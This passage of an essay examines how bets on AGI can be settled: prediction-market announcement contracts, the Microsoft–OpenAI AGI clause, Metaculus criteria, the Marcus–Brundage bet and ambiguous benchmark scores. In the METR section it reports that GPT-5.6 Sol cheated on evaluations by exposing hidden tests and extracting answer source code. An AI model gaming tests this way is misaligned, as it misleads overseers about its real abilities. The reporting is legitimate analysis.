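Judging by the wording alone, Brockman's remarks don't satisfy the any-company contract, and they probably don't satisfy Kalshi's contract on OpenAI. Polymarket's contract is the closest call. No is the better reading, because a personal opinion that "we're there" isn't an announcement that OpenAI "has created" an AGI, but a judge who focused on Brockman's title and the headlines could decide otherwise. If traders formally disputed the result, holders of a crypto token called UMA would vote on it. Manifold's wording named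 Brockman and required only a claim, so Yes would probably have won there if the market had still been open.

As of early October 2026, these remarks were not known to have led to a dispute, clarification or settlement on any of the three contracts. The contracts can still pay out if OpenAI makes a clearer statement before their deadlines.

### Prices before the launch

Around April 2026, Kalshi's traders put the chance of an OpenAI announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Polymarket's price for an announcement before 2027 was 12% on 3 June. The two exchanges' prices for an announcement before 2027 were close despite the difference in wording, which suggests that traders gave little weight to the words "official representative".

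The any-company contract cost more than the OpenAI one. On 28 March its price was 57% for an announcement before 2030 and 62% for one before 2031. By about June these prices had risen to 71% and 73%. The higher price makes sense because a clear enough announcement by OpenAI would win both contracts, while an announcement by anyone else would win only this one. The gap between the March price and OpenAI's 44% a few weeks later implies that traders saw about a 13% chance that another company would announce AGI before 2030 and OpenAI would not. The later rise might mean that traders expected faster progress in AI, or equally that they had listened to Huang and concluded that executives were becoming less careful with the word.

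Some of the prices contradict each other. On 28 March the any-company contract showed a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 and a 48% chance of one before July 2028, even though any announcement before April is also before July. At those prices a trader could have bought No for April at 49 cents and Yes for July at 48 cents, paying 97 cents for a return of at least a dollar. Traders can't always get the displayed prices, and fees could have cancelled out the three-cent difference. But prices with an error like this are a poor source for fine distinctions between one year and the next.

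### When Microsoft's access depended on the word

For several years, far more money depended on whether OpenAI would declare AGI than traders had at stake. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI in return for the right to use its technology. That right did not cover new technology that OpenAI developed after achieving AGI, a limit that *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* calls strange. The limit's stated purpose was to keep such a powerful system from strengthening one large company.

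OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not extend to such a system, according to a page on OpenAI's structure that users quoted on the Manifold market *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI*. The page used the charter's definition, with all the gaps described earlier. OpenAI was therefore in the position Ann would be in if she also judged her bet with Bob.

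The bet's outcome therefore depended heavily on who sat on the board. The board shrank from six members to four during the struggle over Altman's removal in November 2023, while the technology stayed the same. A user on the Manifold page immediately predicted that new members and more influence for Microsoft would lead the board to set a higher bar for declaring AGI.

At the end of 2024, press reports on leaked documents described a different threshold in the companies' agreement. AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors could collect. This is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", since accountants can count profits. But the reported test was whether the systems were able to generate the profits, so if OpenAI wanted to declare AGI before earning the money, someone would have had to judge whether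 they could. The figure is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a chatbot that can't do most jobs. It could also lose money on a system that does every desk job, by selling it too cheaply.

The threshold confused bettors too. On the Manifold market about 2025, one user wrote that OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, so a declaration was probably years away. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim it for Yes to win. The second user was right about the bet, because the profit threshold applied only to a declaration that would cut off Microsoft, not to an executive's claim in an interview.

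In October 2025 the companies moved the final decision from OpenAI's board to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced what depended on a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a verified declaration could still save OpenAI a great deal of money.

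The arrangement lasted about six months. In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates, so neither the payments nor the licences depended on AGI any longer. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through Microsoft's competitors, and the change doesn't prove that a panel could never have reached a verdict. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and billions at stake had tried using a board, a profit figure and a panel to determine whether AGI had arrived, and they kept none of them as a trigger.

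### Why a company might declare AGI, or avoid it

Until April 2026, OpenAI had a direct financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to resist. By the time Brockman spoke in September, nothing he said could change what the companies owed each other. The new agreement made a declaration less profitable for OpenAI, but it also meant that Microsoft, the most likely challenger, no longer had that reason to dispute one. It isn't obvious, then, whether a trader should have raised or lowered the price of Yes when the agreement was announced.

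The remaining reasons to declare AGI are commercial. The word draws attention, which can help a company attract customers, investors and staff even if it hasn't built AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* links Huang's claim, which he repeated in September, to his business. He sells the processors that every AI company needs, and he benefits if people believe those processors have produced something extraordinary.

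A formal claim also carries risks. Critics would publish a list of the system's failures within hours. Governments that had been willing to wait might decide they had to regulate. If the company was selling shares, investors who lost money could sue if the claim turned out to be false or the company couldn't support it. An executive who qualifies the claim with "for me personally" avoids most of these risks and still gets much of the publicity.

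This is a serious problem for announcement contracts, because companies have good reasons to choose ambiguous words. A hint like Brockman's is open to dispute, so the price of Yes again depends partly on what traders think of the judge. Since a contract can't make companies speak plainly, the best its drafters can do is write a strict rule, like Kalshi's any-company rule, that makes the judge less likely to accept a hint.

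A few people also control the event, and others will know about it in advance. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies scrambling to stop their employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. An employee who has read a draft press release knows more about an announcement contract than the best AI forecaster. Kalshi's any-company rule bars trading by anyone with important non-public information and by employees of the news organisations it uses as sources, but the ban may be hard to enforce. In most bets on the future, an insider can only learn the result early, but here an executive who holds Yes shares could cause that result simply by announcing AGI.

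### Speech and capability

An announcement contract forecasts what a company will say. To get from there to what its machines can do, a reader needs two further estimates: how likely the company is to announce AGI if it has one, and how likely it is to announce AGI if it doesn't. The price combines them:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Kalshi's traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 44%. Ann might agree because she thinks OpenAI has a 40% chance of having AGI by then, an 80% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 20% chance of claiming it if it doesn't. That gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. Bob might agree with Ann on the 80%, but put the chance of AGI at 20% and the chance of a false claim, if OpenAI doesn't have it, at 35%. His total is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 44%. Ann thinks AGI is twice as likely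 as Bob does, but they can't use this contract to bet against each other because they agree on the chance of an announcement.

An announcement wouldn't make them agree either. Of Ann's 44 points, 32 come from cases in which OpenAI really has AGI, so she would then put the chance that the claim is true at about 73%. Bob would put it at 16 out of 44, or about 36%. He could lose the bet, pay, and still reasonably believe that AGI probably hadn't arrived.

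Investors seem to have treated Huang's second declaration much as Bob would. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that they didn't care. Economists expect the prospect of explosive growth to raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), and a chief executive can't raise those by declaring that AGI has arrived.

Even so, announcement contracts have the strong practical advantage of being easy to check. The judge needs a web browser and perhaps an hour, whereas establishing that a machine can do most paid work might take months, expert graders and access to a system that its owner keeps private. Anyone can read the statement and see whether the judge got it right. If the rule is strict enough, the judge also doesn't need an opinion about AGI. Under Kalshi's any-company rule, two people who disagree about whether Astra is an AGI should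 still reach the same verdict on Brockman's remarks.

A company's staff also know things that outsiders don't, including how their unreleased systems perform, so an announcement is some evidence even to a sceptic. It would raise Bob's estimate of the chance of AGI from 20% to 36%. For some people, the announcement matters regardless of what the machine can do. Until October 2025, a declaration of AGI could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, so a Microsoft shareholder worried about that had good reason to want a contract that paid out on a declaration.

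Ann and Bob can use such a contract too, as long as they describe it as a bet on what OpenAI will announce. If they want to test their views of the technology, they need a bet that settles on something an AI system does.

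## Bets that settle on a list of tasks

Ann and Bob can bet on what AI does by listing some tasks and agreeing how many a system must complete. Metaculus users have for years forecast when AI will complete two such lists. A third list is the subject of a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

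### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

In January 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony opened the question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early copy of the question is titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Anyone who had bet on "AGI as Metaculus defines it" would later have found that Metaculus used much the same tests to define weakly general AI.

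The criteria describe a single "unified" software system that passes four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, shared a tally in which AI had passed all but one of them. The tally came from social media posts, not audited results.

| Test | Pass mark | System credited in the tally |
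|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person | Reliably good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5, on a weaker version |
| Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve | 90% | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 75th percentile, working from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
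| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984 | All 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play | None |

Anyone can still run the Winograd and SAT tests, because the questions are public. (In a Winograd schema such as "The cup wouldn't fit in the box because it was too small", the reader has to work out that "it" is the box.) But the questions and their answers may also have been in a model's training data. Metaculus set no limit on this overlap for Winograd schemas. For the SAT, the original rule allowed fewer than ten exams in the training data, plus any amount of other mathematics. Few developers could show that they had kept to that limit, because they train models on huge collections of text. A later copy of the criteria omits the limit, which makes the test easier to pass but also removes a condition that outsiders couldn't have checked.

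There is no public record of a general-purpose system exploring all of Montezuma's Revenge within the 100 hours, possibly because nobody has tried. In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. It finished in about 24 hours at a list price of $571, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The same set-up might not satisfy the Metaculus rule, which allows only visual input and standard controls. CozyBlaze's software gave Astra the position of the player's character as well as screenshots, and it paused the game between moves.

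The Turing test is the hardest of the four to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the contest up to 2018. Four judges questioned four chatbots and four people in 25-minute rounds, and a chatbot had to fool half of the judges to win silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. The question about weakly general AI stayed open because it requires only a test of the type that would win the prize. Somebody now has to organise such a test and persuade Metaculus that it is similar enough.

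The word "reliably" adds a difficulty because Metaculus doesn't specify how often the system must win. The word can't mean that the system always wins, because even a perfect imitator would sometimes lose by chance, as the essay on the prize points out. If each judge can only guess, the machine fools each one with probability ½, so it has an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two out of four and a 47% chance of winning twice in a row.

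Better AI doesn't automatically do better on this test. A judge who finds one weak spot can keep pressing on it, and some of the weak spots are strengths. A chatbot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human, and neither does one that politely refuses a dangerous request in the manner of a commercial assistant. A developer who wanted to pass would have to train a system to hide what it knows. (The same difficulty affects bets that rest on a Turing test alone, such as the one between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil.)

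The requirement that the system be "unified" excludes a bundle of specialist programs. The system must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing Montezuma's Revenge. But a developer could further train one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. That model would count as unified because it could do all three tasks and talk about them, even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else. The criteria restrict such training only through the original limit on SAT papers and the cap on hours of play.

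### Why the forecast moved later while AI improved

In early 2020 Metaculus users expected this system in about 2051. By mid-2023 their median was 25 years earlier, in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median has since moved later. It was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 two months after that, and August 2028 in July 2026. AI improved a great deal between August 2025 and July 2026, but the expected date moved 16 months later.

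Waiting alone could produce a shift of that size. In August 2025 the forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three-quarters before 5 June 2030. Once 9 January had passed without a resolution, the first quarter was ruled out. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%. That date is between April 2027 and June 2030, or in November 2028 if the forecasters had spread their probability evenly over that period. Someone who learned only that the question was still open could therefore have moved their median about 19 months later. The crowd moved by less, so its members may well have been impressed by the progress in AI and still have ended up with a later date.

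The settlement date also depends on when someone stages the tests. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible?* suggested that, if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when someone would find it worthwhile. A company that can advertise new mathematical results has little reason to spend a month on an Atari game and a defunct chatbot contest. Suppose AI can already pass all four tests, but each year there is only a 20% chance that someone arranges an acceptable demonstration. The chance of still having no result after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the median wait stays at about three years however good AI becomes.

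The median is also unstable. At another time in 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than the July figure. Anyone who uses the median to set odds should note the date they read it.

### The harder list and the model car

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the other Metaculus question, reproduces the harder list of criteria and also requires one unified system. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a wide-ranging set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, with one answer allowed per problem.

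For the last requirement, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given a suitable robot body and instructions that a person could read. One successful demonstration is enough.

Language models have recently become much better at controlling robots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes his company's tests with a four-legged robot in *Import AI 466* (2026). In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all, and people working with Claude needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, failed to reposition a ball but completed all the other tasks in under ten minutes. That failure is more relevant to Metaculus's question than the successes at moving a robot dog around, because assembling a model car requires picking up, turning and fitting together many small parts.

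*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a wider range of bodies, including a robotic arm and a simulated humanoid. It also varied how much the model had to do itself, from commanding the motors directly to giving more general instructions. A bettor would need to know which of these levels of control counts. Metaculus requires the system to work "autonomously" with "appropriate actuators", which a judge could read as either allowing or forbidding ready-made routines for gripping and turning parts.

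This question can resolve in three ways: a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts of his choice. The developers' statement has to be about these criteria, so Greg Brockman's "I do think we're there" would not be enough. In the early copy of the easier question, the same committee of three rules only when there is a dispute.

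Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the summer of 2026, and neither is known to have resolved since. A resolution could be backdated, because the official date is the day the developers first publicly described the system and its abilities. If a committee decided in 2028 that Astra had qualified all along, the official date could be September 2026, and forecasters who had moved their median forecasts to later dates would have moved them in the wrong direction.

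### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in which AI would have to meet three of five benchmarks to count as AGI. Over the next two years he published more lists, which supplied the tasks for the bet that he and Brundage announced in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely.

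If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They say how many tasks belong to each level of difficulty, and the grouping below follows the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same with new novels; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
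| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. That is a lot of confidence to have in this list. The first two levels contain only six tasks, so AI must do at least two of the four hardest even if it does everything else. Suppose Brundage was certain of the six easier tasks and gave each of the four hardest the same, independent chance *q*. His chance of winning would be

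1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³

which reaches 91% only when *q* is about 69%. He would have to think it more likely than not, by a wide margin, that AI will write prize-calibre books and make Nobel-calibre discoveries within three years. Any doubt about the easier tasks pushes the figure higher. If the four outcomes tend to go together, he needs more confidence still, because two successes out of four are then less likely to come from luck spread across separate attempts.

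Other forecasters were less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, the 54 users who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average. Marcus's confidence is harder to infer, because he should accept these terms even if he gives AI a chance of success as high as 91%. He and Brundage added a note warning readers about this difficulty.

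They also promised that each would donate his own stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The break-even probability is still 91% for someone who cares where the money goes. But each gives up the same amount whether he wins or loses, which weakens the bet as a test of what they believe.

### What the judges may decide

A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, will settle the bet. The judges can consult anyone they like, take months to decide, and form their own view of how general a system is.

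The judges also have to decide whether AI could do a task that nobody has used it to do. Marcus and Brundage didn't want AI to fail a task merely because no company saw any profit in it, so a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, which they put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This avoids the problem with Metaculus's tests, which settle nothing until someone runs them. But it makes it harder for the bet to pass the clairvoyant test, because a clairvoyant can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody ran. The judges would have to run the experiment or guess. Running all ten at the full allowance would take $10 million of computing, while the bet has $22,000 at stake.

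The rule on tailored systems is a compromise too. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but a developer may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, much as a person would study films before writing a screenplay. The rule gives no number to separate these cases, so if one model did all the writing and another did the code and mathematics, the judges would have to decide whether the pair was general enough.

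Marcus and Brundage have amended two of the tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match those in the New York Times in length and quality, a high standard for a task they consider within reach of ordinary adults. They also changed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it, discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. The judges should now use only proofs that rely on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that need a limited amount of extra reading. The published limit is still "N" pages, to be announced. To pass, the AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields.

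Marcus and Brundage describe this as a softening, and it does exclude the most obscure proofs, but requiring a perfect score is still severe. A system that converts each paper correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and would need about 96.6% reliability for an even chance.

### Where the ten tasks stand

The judges have not ruled on any task, and the deadline is more than a year away. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had done more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". After Astra's launch in September 2026, he said that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, according to gleem, a forum user who quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI*. But Marcus is a party to the bet and has an obvious interest in reading the tasks strictly.

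The public evidence is strongest on games and mathematics. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The skill tested is close to the one in the video-game task, but the puzzles were built for a test, and the bet requires almost any new game. The Portal run used a commercial game and cost far less than $1 million, but Portal isn't new, and a day of play is at the long end of "a few minutes or hours".

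Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that an internal version had produced new results on ten major open mathematics problems. Zvi explains in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This is impressive evidence for the proof task, but it doesn't settle the task, because the judges are supposed to test 20 papers from the existing literature. The model was converting its own arguments, and OpenAI chose which successes to publish. Zvi also cautions that a valid Lean proof may not prove the claim its title suggests.

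The same results are also relevant to the task of making Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". People at OpenAI chose the problems and helped prepare the manuscripts. A judge might allow this help, since human scientists also get problems from other people and have editors. The task also requires the discoveries to be "paradigm-shifting", and it is less clear that solving a famous problem meets that requirement.

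No well-known test follows the terms of the bet for the other seven tasks. In January 2025 Metaculus users gave a 99% chance that AI could read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. But Marcus's low count is possible even if AI usually succeeds at such tasks, because the bet requires reliability, code without bugs and briefs without a single invented case. A sceptical judge could therefore fail a system that does better than most people.

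### Are these lists too odd to be useful?

Almost no one could do three of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and a reader made a similar complaint in a comment on the original announcement. The objection is correct about what a loss for Brundage would show, since he pays if AI does only seven of the tasks, even if it could do nearly everything an ordinary person can do at a desk.

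Metaculus's easier list can err in both directions. A system that proves new theorems can fail because nobody has shown it playing a game from 1984, while a model with narrow extra training might pass without being general. The harder list may not be much safer. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure reflects little more than a few opinions.

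Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on a fixed set of tasks doesn't establish general intelligence, which requires a system to cope with unfamiliar situations. Yet Marcus agreed with Brundage that eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. The two positions are compatible, because strong evidence can fall short of proof, but they suggest that Marcus could pay up in 2028 and still deny that AGI had arrived.

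The reply to these objections is that a varied list of tasks is hard to game. A developer can train a model for one famous test, but training one model to handle films, novels, legal briefs, software and mathematics is already a good part of the way to building a general system. This argument doesn't work well for Metaculus's easier list, because three of its four tests have fixed, public targets that a determined team could prepare for together. It works better for Marcus and Brundage's list, mainly because so many of the tasks use material the system can't have seen, such as a new film, novel or game.

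Brundage can also win with two of the ten tasks on their list undone, so a single odd task can't delay the result, as Montezuma's Revenge can on Metaculus. But if the judges never accept that a machine has written a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, he needs all eight of the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery and the perfect score on proofs. Ann and Bob could keep the unseen material, still allow two tasks to go undone, and replace the prize-calibre tasks with ordinary professional ones. They would still need someone to judge whether work such as an obituary was good enough.

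## Why one benchmark can give two answers

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Ann and Bob might bet that a system will score 85% on a named benchmark by a named day, and expect to settle by looking up the score. In September 2026 they could have found two scores, even though a benchmark seems to spare them any argument about whether an obituary is good enough.

### Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3

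ARC-AGI-3 is the set of unfamiliar puzzle games that GPT-6 Astra played so well. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the goal and what each move does by experimenting. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. It compares the number of actions an AI needs with the median for people who completed the same level.

On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

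| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

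Ann would have won a bet on 85% with any of the Provider Adapter scores and lost it with any of the Standard ones. Both sets come from ARC Prize, which built the test. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so a contract that refers to "the official score" doesn't specify which score settles the bet.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

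OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that tests should use these features because OpenAI's products do. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out each game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once that passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

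ARC Prize replies that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI's argument seems stronger if the comparison is with people, since the human players didn't forget their plans after each move. But a harness can do more than restore a model's memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a bet allowed any harness, that result might have settled it without Astra.

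The effort setting and a cost limit can also change the winner. With the Standard harness, Astra passed 60% only at maximum effort. If Ann and Bob had set a cost limit of $20,000 to exclude wasteful runs, they would have excluded every run on the Standard harness and kept four on the Provider Adapter.

The published scores also varied by source. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's table gave it as 62.7%, so the result of a bet on 65% would have depended on which source counted. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the live version gave it as 99.99%. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. The comparable score for Astra was 62.7%.

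### How long is a task if the model cheats?

People also bet on the "50% time horizon" published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In some tasks it included code in its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer.

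METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. If METR throws out the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours. Ann would lose a bet on "at least 24 hours" under METR's usual method and win it under either of the others. The choice of method could also change who wins a bet on which company leads. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

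Counting every attempt with cheating as a failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. Counting them all as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The 95% confidence interval, METR's range of plausible values, then runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of 40-hour weeks.

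The usual method also gives a wide range, from 5 to 40 hours, so a contract has to specify whether the central estimate or the bottom of the range must pass the threshold. It should state what happens if a tester publishes a number but says it isn't reliable. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so Bob could argue that METR never measured Sol's time horizon.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. If a contract depends on an outside tester, the parties should check whether the company being tested can block publication of a result.

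### When the test itself changes

Correcting a benchmark can change who wins a bet, even if AI hasn't changed. Epoch AI has corrected the problem set for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and audits have found faults in SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs software. Suppose a system gets 42 of 50 problems right, or 84%, and the organisers then remove five faulty problems. If the system had failed four of the five, its score rises to 41 out of 45, or 91%, and a bet that it would score at least 90% goes from lost to won.

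Other tests change because AI is catching up. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an "Intelligence Index", and TNW reports that the firm released a version with harder tasks the day after publishing its results for Astra. A contract that requires "65 on the Intelligence Index" becomes harder to win each time the tasks get harder.

Companies also revise the scores they report. OpenAI's launch page first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. A judge using that page to settle a bet on whether the model would reach 80% could have ruled either way, depending on when they read it.

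A Polymarket contract for 2025 would resolve to Yes if none of several AI events happened, including a score of 90% on FrontierMath and one of 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. If there was no clear information by 31 January 2026, the contract would treat the events as not having happened. This deadline ensures that the bet settles, but it doesn't help traders if a test has two versions with conflicting results.

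If the organisers withdraw the test, any valid result from before the withdrawal should still count, and the stakes should be returned only if there is none. Cancelling the bet automatically could deprive Ann of a win she had earned, because the organisers may withdraw the test when AI has become too good at it.

The terms that Ann and Bob need follow from these cases.

| Term | A rule they could use |
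|---|---|
| Version | The problem set and marking rules as they stood on the day of signing, with corrections either all accepted or all ignored |
| Harness and effort | One named harness, at whichever effort setting scores highest |
| Attempts | One official run, or a stated number of runs and whether the best or the average counts |
| Cost | A limit on the whole run, in dollars of a named year, or expressly no limit |
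| Tester | The test's owner or a named outside body, and the page on which the result must appear |
| Cheating | Failure, unless the tester reports no usable result, in which case the model needs a new run |
| Withdrawal | Earlier valid results stand, and otherwise the stakes go back |

Whether a system passes a benchmark can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. A system with a 1% chance of passing on each independent run has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs. If a company reports only the successful run, a poor system looks like a good one.

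### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, was an April 2022 response to a forum post claiming a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet that at most one of seven things would happen by a deadline. Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked at how badly he had chosen.

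| What had to happen | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone gets 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Likely if existing trends continued |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
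| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, with one answer each | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still a good prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not far enough to match human drivers |

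Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against the proposers' $500 on the deadline of 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on 1 January 2030. The proposers also offered a series of two-year contracts. To break even, Tomás B. needed a 50% chance that at least two of the seven would happen, which would require a 23% chance of each if they were independent and equally likely. Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance, and a reader objected that someone could believe the original claim of 30% and still sensibly refuse those odds. Barnett answered that the tasks fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should be far more confident about two of them.

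Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Both paid, although Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet. He expected to lose, and thought winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. So the two men never had to use their careful definitions, which even set a maximum error rate for the dishwashing robot, to settle a dispute. About three years after the offer, a reader noted that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics tasks but not the two real-world ones.

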